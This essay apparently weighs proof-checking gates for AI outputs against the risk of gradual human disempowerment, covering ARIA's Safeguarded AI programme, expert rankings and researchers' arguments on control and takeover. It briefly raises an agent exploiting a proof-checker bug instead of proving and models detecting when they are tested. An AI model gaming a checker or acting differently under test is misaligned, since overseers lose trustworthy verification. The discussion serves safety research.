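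A proof-checking gate that removes more errors could make human reviewers less likely to notice the ones that remain. Suppose, using invented rates, that an official in a benefits office reviews 100 of the AI's awards a day and one in 100 is wrong. She finds an error about once a day, so she has good reason to keep reading. A gate would remove most of these errors and leave those that come from a wrong specification or an outdated register. If these occur once in 10,000 awards, she would meet one every 100 working days, and many people would stop checking long before that. The error she misses may also be repeated, because a mistake in the specification affects every claim of the same kind.

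The checker can fail too. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in the kernel that checks Lean proofs, and some people began to wonder whether an agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an agent do this without being asked to. But he and his colleagues took the possibility seriously enough to encourage people to develop more independent checkers, since two programs are unlikely to share the same bug. There are now 36 such checkers.

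### What people gain from proofs

Breitner also wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it works correctly. When Alpöge published his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, other people used con-leche to test it, so they didn't have to trust Alpöge, Anthropic or Claude. Such independence would be useful to a tenants' association that wanted to audit a ministry, or to a small country that had to rely on another country's AI.

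Proof checking isn't available to everyone. When Buzzard tried to check Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Auditors who have to borrow a computer from the company they are auditing are not fully independent of it.

Proofs also reduce how much people have to read. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite groups. The file that states the theorem draws on more than 250,000 lines of AI-written Lean code, but only about 5,600 of them contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means. A careful reader can rely on the checker for the rest. However, Buzzard hasn't met anybody who claims to have checked the definitions of the sporadic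 groups, the 26 exceptions in the classification. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is correct is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

The formula for a housing award is two lines long, and a tenant's lawyer could read it. A specification for a whole ministry might be closer in length to those 5,600 lines, and reading it would require willing people and someone to pay them.

Proofs could also help rivals agree to hold back. Suppose two regional benefits offices compete for funding, and both would like their officials to go on deciding a fifth of all claims, but only if the other office does the same. If both keep to this, each gets a result of 3 a year. If neither does, each gets 2. If one secretly delegates everything, it gets 4 and the other gets 1, until the other finds out and delegates everything as well. Suppose each office values next year's result at 80% of this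 year's. If cheating stays hidden for $k$ years, honesty pays at least as well as cheating as long as

$$0.8^k \geq \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

That is true for three years ($0.8^3 = 0.512$) but not for four ($0.8^4 \approx 0.41$). Without inspections, an office might well hide its cheating for four years, whereas a monthly certificate would let the other office find out within weeks.

The certificates would not have to reveal anyone's file. As in Ammann's example of the computing cluster, each office could prove only that officials had signed a fifth of last month's decisions. That statement is simple enough to specify, and requiring proof of it would limit the share of decisions delegated to AI, which a check on each award doesn't do. The same method could work between companies or between governments that want to keep people in charge of certain decisions.

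ARIA lists what is still missing. A proof's value depends on how many parties are willing to act on it, and, as Dickson objected, they also have to know that it describes the system in use. The bank's check of the log would settle part of this for the benefits offices, but a foreign ministry or an army has no such outside record. The political obstacles may be greater. Ammann wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on putting powerful AI behind gates had become less likely, and a treaty to limit delegation would require governments to give up more than such an agreement would.

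## Why researchers who fear gradual disempowerment give proof checking little weight

The researchers who developed the idea of gradual disempowerment have explained why they don't expect alignment or safety testing to prevent it. Most of their statements are about aligned or well-tested AI in general, so applying them to proof gates is partly an inference. They give three reasons to expect little from proofs: a proof about one output concerns the wrong object, nobody can yet specify the right one, and money and talent would do more good in work on institutions, measurement and coordination. The main exception is Nora Ammann, who helped write the central papers on both subjects and now runs a proof-checking programme.

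### Proofs about the wrong object

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper led by Jan Kulveit and Raymond Douglas, argues that aligning individual AI systems is not enough. Kulveit and his colleagues expect aligning a whole society to be harder than aligning one powerful AI.

If alignment isn't enough to prevent gradual disempowerment, proof checking isn't either, because a certificate guarantees less. An aligned AI does what its designers want even in cases nobody wrote down, while a certificate covers one output and one written rule. But this inference doesn't hold for every use of proofs. For example, a certificate that officials signed a fifth of last month's decisions can reassure a competing benefits office, which an AI's alignment with its own designers can't do.

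Andrew Critch made a related point in 2020, in an online exchange about how people could keep up with a society that AI makes harder to understand. When another participant suggested AI systems that represent people's interests well, Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everyone's agency in this way would not automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. AI that serves its own user gives people new things to fight about, such as whether somebody else's AI is acting fairly. At the time, he thought the largest part of existential risk from AI came from problems other than single misaligned systems.

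Proofs don't remove this difficulty. If every tenant and landlord had an AI that pressed their case and certified each filing as lawful, the courts might receive a hundred valid filings for each one they get now, and the side with more computing power would probably win. But Critch wanted developers to build AI that fits into society from the start, by being transparent and letting outsiders see that it is beneficial and fair. A public specification helps with that, so his comment is more an argument against relying on certificates alone than against proof checking itself.

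David Krueger, another co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, helped to set up the UK's AI Safety Institute and left it in early 2024. He explained his views in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, two interviews with Henri Mattila from April and June 2026. Krueger thinks many of AI's dangers are more likely to have social causes than technical ones. A company might deliberately build an AI that ruthlessly pursues profit because such an AI is competitive, and that AI could meet its specification perfectly. He calls the underlying pressure "adopt or die". The people who take themselves out of decisions fastest end up with the most money, he says, but their AI decides how to spend it. He can imagine shareholders suing a company for letting a person make a business decision.

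Krueger left the institute partly because he thought its work, mostly technical research and safety testing, was inadequate. He thinks testing gives false assurances, and he is troubled that models seem to detect when they are being tested. The concern about detection doesn't apply to proofs, because a certificate's validity doesn't depend on whether the AI detects the check. "Adopt or die" still applies, because a gate that makes AI more reliable can make it more attractive to adopt.

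### No agreed property to prove

A proof about society might address gradual disempowerment even if proofs about single outputs don't, but it would need a precise claim to prove. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in August 2025 that claims such as "humans won't be able to advocate for their own interests" are very vague and hard to make precise. Somebody first has to define what it means for a group to want something, and then work out what would have happened if it had wanted something else.

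Duvenaud was talking about forecasting and measurement, but a specification would need the same definitions. The formal measures of influence run into both difficulties.

Kulveit and colleagues write that researchers lack a compelling vision of how very capable AI could be part of society while people keep meaningful influence, and that it is unclear what it means for a large, complex system to serve individuals. If they are right, better formal languages won't help much yet, because nobody knows what to write in them.

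Duvenaud considers this groundwork the most basic job, and he mentioned two projects. Deger Turan, who heads the forecasting platform Metaculus and also co-authored the paper, is working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. Duvenaud's own project is with Alec Radford, one of the creators of GPT. They want to train a language model only on text written before 1930 and ask it how likely various newspaper headlines from 1940 are. Once they have found a method that works well on the past, they can apply it to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask about 2035. This way, they don't have to decide in advance which number matters, such as the share of people with jobs.

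This is an appealing way around the problem of definitions, but every society in the historical data depended on human labour. A method could therefore predict the 1940s well and still miss the change Duvenaud fears.

### Where money and people should go

Duvenaud said that work on preventing a loss of control over AI is still "massively underinvested in", but he thinks the question of how to "align civilisation" gets even less investment relative to its importance. His major reservation is that progress on this question is much harder. He also conceded that it is not neglected in one sense, because nobody opposes better institutions. But he thinks too few people who believe that the quality of institutions will decide whether the future goes well at all are designing institutions that use language models as a tool.

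Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of work. The first is to collect the measurements that researchers have so far only partly obtained. The second is to limit AI through measures such as mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human participation in important sectors. The third is to strengthen people's influence directly, with faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue faithfully for the people they represent, and better forecasting tools, such as conditional prediction markets, where people bet on what would happen if a government adopted a policy. The fourth is basic research on aligning a whole civilisation of people and machines, which could draw on ecology, institutional economics and the study of complex systems.

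One of these researchers' suggestions resembles a proof gate. They would require AI systems or their outputs to be highly understandable to people, so that people can still navigate law, science and public institutions without help. The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis easily passes a proof gate but would fail this requirement.

Krueger's organisation, Evitable, campaigns for enforceable international limits on AI capabilities. He has suggested that the most robust way to end the race would be to stop producing advanced AI chips. Mattila objects that this would give governments extraordinary authority over information and private business, and that the burden of proof lies with those who want to intervene.

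None of these researchers is confident in the alternatives to technical fixes. Kulveit and colleagues write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment, and they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps. Duvenaud predicts that politicians will promise to keep humans in the loop and then find that competition leaves them no workable way to do it. These researchers still have a low opinion of technical fixes because they think the unsolved problem is elsewhere, and that few people are working on it.

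### How threat models drive the ranking

Much of the disagreement comes from what people fear most, which a small calculation can show. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a proof gate prevents 30% of disasters caused by a single AI system, such as an AI that attacks a power grid, and 2% of gradual loss of influence. If a person puts a share $p_1$ of the total risk on single-system disasters and a share $p_2$ on gradual loss, the gate removes this much of the risk:

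$$V = 0.3\,p_1 + 0.02\,p_2$$

Someone who puts 50% on single systems and 10% on gradual loss values the gate at 0.152. Someone with the reverse split values it at 0.04, almost four times less, although both agree completely on what the gate can do. (The other 40% of the risk comes from dangers that the gate doesn't affect.)

The table also includes a gate that could prevent 20% of gradual loss, and a programme on institutions that prevents 2% of single-system disasters and 15% of gradual loss.

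| | Mostly fears single systems (50% and 10%) | Mostly fears gradual loss (10% and 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Proof gate | 0.152 | 0.04 |
| Gate that prevents 20% of gradual loss | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Work on institutions | 0.025 | 0.077 |

The two people would fund different things with the ordinary gate, but both would choose proofs with the better gate if the costs were the same. Their disagreement therefore depends mainly on how much of the gradual loss a gate could prevent, which depends on whether anyone can write human influence into a specification.

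On these numbers, work on institutions is the better choice only if gradual loss makes up more than about 2.2 times as much of the risk as single systems do. Someone who thinks the two are equally dangerous should still fund the ordinary gate first.

The calculation treats the two dangers as separate, but a society that escapes one can still suffer the other. We can account for this by reading the shares as the probabilities of each disaster. For the person who mostly fears gradual loss, the gate prevents a single-system disaster in 3 futures out of 100. Gradual loss occurs in 50 of the 90 futures without a single-system disaster, or 56%, so it would also occur in more than half of those 3. The value of the gate therefore falls from 0.04 to about 0.024. For the other person, it falls only from 0.152 to about 0.123.

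Real estimates are harder to place in such a table. Duvenaud puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70% to 80%, meaning the destruction of almost everything he values, even if some people are still alive in some form. Wiblin asked him to divide the figure between sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave only the total. He said it would be just 5% to 10% if he considered a future of freely competing machines valuable, so most of his concern is about where competition leads. But he also thinks the most likely future is one where society gets some way along gradual disempowerment and then fails at alignment or suffers a much faster takeover. Someone with that view has reason to want both kinds of work.

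Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch as writing in 2024 that there is an additional 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. But a critic who considers such a loss of control far less likely than the other dangers of AI could accept every limit of proof gates and still want to build them.

### What expert rankings asked

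Two expert rankings from 2025 and 2026 cover nearby questions. Neither asked about gradual disempowerment.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings from 53 specialists on 105 technical research areas. Respondents rated each area's importance and tractability from 1 to 5. An area was important if solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in damage. It was tractable if an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The survey multiplied the two average ratings to get a score out of 25. None of the five highest-scoring areas is about proofs. Research on how new abilities emerge as models grow scored highest, at 21.25. Three of the next four areas were tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping to build biological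 weapons or deceiving people, and the other was the monitoring of AI agents.

This is weak evidence of what people who fear gradual disempowerment would choose, because O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left out governance and social factors. A loss of influence also need not kill a hundred people or cost $10 billion, at least not for a long time. The nearest subject on the list, interactions between several AI systems, consistently scored well. The scores come from very few people, with three rating the importance of the top area and four its tractability. Respondents rated only fields they knew, and the survey team had found many respondents by looking up who wrote important papers in each field, so enthusiasm for their own subjects probably affected the results.

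Formal verification does appear in the other ranking. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked experts from industry, government and civil society how important different projects were for advancing AI security, which includes protecting AI systems from theft and containing AI agents that might attack their hosts. One project was to develop provable guarantees that an AI can't take specific actions, such as copying itself out of its servers. It ranked ninth in importance, with a score of 35.20, but scored only 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The most cost-effective project, a public hub for security resources, scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness and 8.75 for importance.

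The gap comes from the formula, which divides importance by the effort required and by the number of existing projects plus one:

$$\text{cost-effectiveness} = \frac{\text{importance}}{\text{effort} \times (\text{existing projects} + 1)}$$

Working backwards from the scores gives a denominator roughly 300 times larger for provable guarantees than for the hub. The formula reflects Duvenaud's point about neglect, because one more project adds less to a field that already has many.

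The importance score is less exact than its two decimal places suggest. Gekker and colleagues converted marks from 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them. With 14 workshop participants, a score of 35.20 is possible only if ten people rated the project and three gave it a 5, five a 4 and two a 3. If one of the five who gave it a 4 had given it a 5, the score would have been 44.2 and the project would have come fourth. One of the paper's authors co-founded a company that makes tools for overseeing AI agents, and the paper discloses that its recommendations on formal verification could help that company's business.

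This ranking is evidence that some security experts consider proofs a valuable but expensive defense against the kind of danger in the first column of the invented table, but it contains no information about the second column.

### The replies

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro claimed in 2023 that mathematical proof is the only path that guarantees safe, controllable AI. They start from Gödel's completeness theorem, which implies that a statement has a proof if it is true in every situation its assumptions allow. A computer has a finite number of states, so they reason that if no proof exists that it will stay safe, there must be some way for it to become unsafe, and a sufficiently powerful AI might find that way.

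This argument is strong for machines with a complete formal description, but it requires a written safety property. There is no agreed statement of what human influence is, so there is nothing to prove or refute. The argument also implies only that a missing proof is dangerous, not that a society is safe because its machines have proofs.

Tegmark and Omohundro hope that networks of "provable contracts", rules that secure hardware enforces before an action takes place, could make everyone bear the costs they impose on others. They think this might eliminate social dilemmas, in which each side gains by acting selfishly but all end up worse off. In the model of competing benefits offices, the pressure to delegate was 0.5 a year, so an automatic charge of 0.5 a year on each delegating office would remove it, with no need for a court to collect the charge. But somebody would have to estimate the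 harm to set the charge, and an office outside the network would pay nothing.

They list a framework for "provably compliant governance" among the problems still to solve. They also warn that no amount of technical safety work will be enough if the first company to build superintelligence captures its own government, a view close to Krueger's.

David Dalrymple has also tried to go beyond checking single outputs, with a list of prohibitions and a bargaining solver meant to protect people's interests at the level of society. If anything could raise a gate's effect on gradual loss from 2% to 20%, it would probably be this kind of work, but so far that is only a hope.

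A more modest defence of gates is that, by preventing faster disasters, they could give people more time to repair their institutions. Ammann made a similar argument in early 2025. She thought that securing critical infrastructure would make it harder for a rogue AI or a malicious person to cause large-scale havoc, which could preserve society's ability to get through the arrival of advanced AI. Even Krueger's programme might need proofs, since governments that agree to limit AI would want evidence that the others are complying. The extra time is worth much less if nobody uses it, or if a cheap gate speeds up delegation in the meantime.

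### Nora Ammann and Safeguarded AI

Ammann already worked at ARIA when *Gradual Disempowerment* appeared. Her two positions can be reconciled because she never presented proof checking as a cure for everything. In the same 2025 defence, she wrote that it suits AI systems too capable for people to deal with directly and safely, perhaps because they could exploit human psychology, but not capable enough to discover new physics by calculation alone. The aim is to contain such a system and still get useful work out of it, which is different from keeping a parliament or a labour market responsive to people.

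Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, from early 2024, proposed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. Its political aim was to use that demonstration to build a consensus that people should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", ARIA's term for proof gates. A gated service would then be the safer alternative to a general-purpose chatbot.

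The programme changed course in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He had planned to fund a team to develop specialised AI for the gatekeeper workflow, but many of the abilities this AI needed now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. He thought he would probably choose none of the applicants, and when a colleague suggested stopping the selection, he quickly agreed. ARIA moved £18 million from this work to its open-source toolkit for writing and checking formal models. As a first demonstration, Dalrymple suggested a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use.

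ARIA later also cancelled a planned call for applications that control physical systems, and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that the speed of progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. If a company can get the same abilities from an ungated model, any proof gate constrains only those who choose to use it or are legally required to.

ARIA's stated reasons for changing course were the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyber threats, not gradual disempowerment. But the result fits what Krueger and Kulveit expect, because the safer route was voluntary and companies went ahead without it.

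Ammann has since succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, and Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. In January 2026 Ammann discussed both of her concerns in a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026). The two catastrophes in its full title are domination and chaos, and the institute describes the risks she covered as rogue AI and runaway competition. Her suggestions included formal guarantees and secure infrastructure, but also AI-supported bargaining.

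Ammann published a new thesis for the programme on 20 May 2026, and it is less politically ambitious than the original. Ammann (2026) writes that international consensus on gatekeepers is now less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient. She also raises the central worry of *Gradual Disempowerment* in this document about proofs. Under the heading "Stewardship", she asks whether institutions can absorb and govern the technology "without losing the channels through which humans currently keep those institutions broadly aligned", and what mechanisms could sustain accountability and let people contest decisions once the technology is in use.

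Ammann, who directs one of the best-funded programmes on proof checking, treats the loss of human influence as an open problem that proofs don't solve, and she wants help with it from the social sciences. Her programme nevertheless spends far more on proofs than on that problem. ARIA is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, which will test whether AI can produce proofs for software and hardware in everyday use, including code on millions of Android phones. Its call for research on deliberation, bargaining and governance offered less than a sixth as much. These sums are a poor guide to Ammann's own priorities, because ARIA set up the programme to develop technology, and a team of economists or lawyers costs less than one that verifies an operating system.
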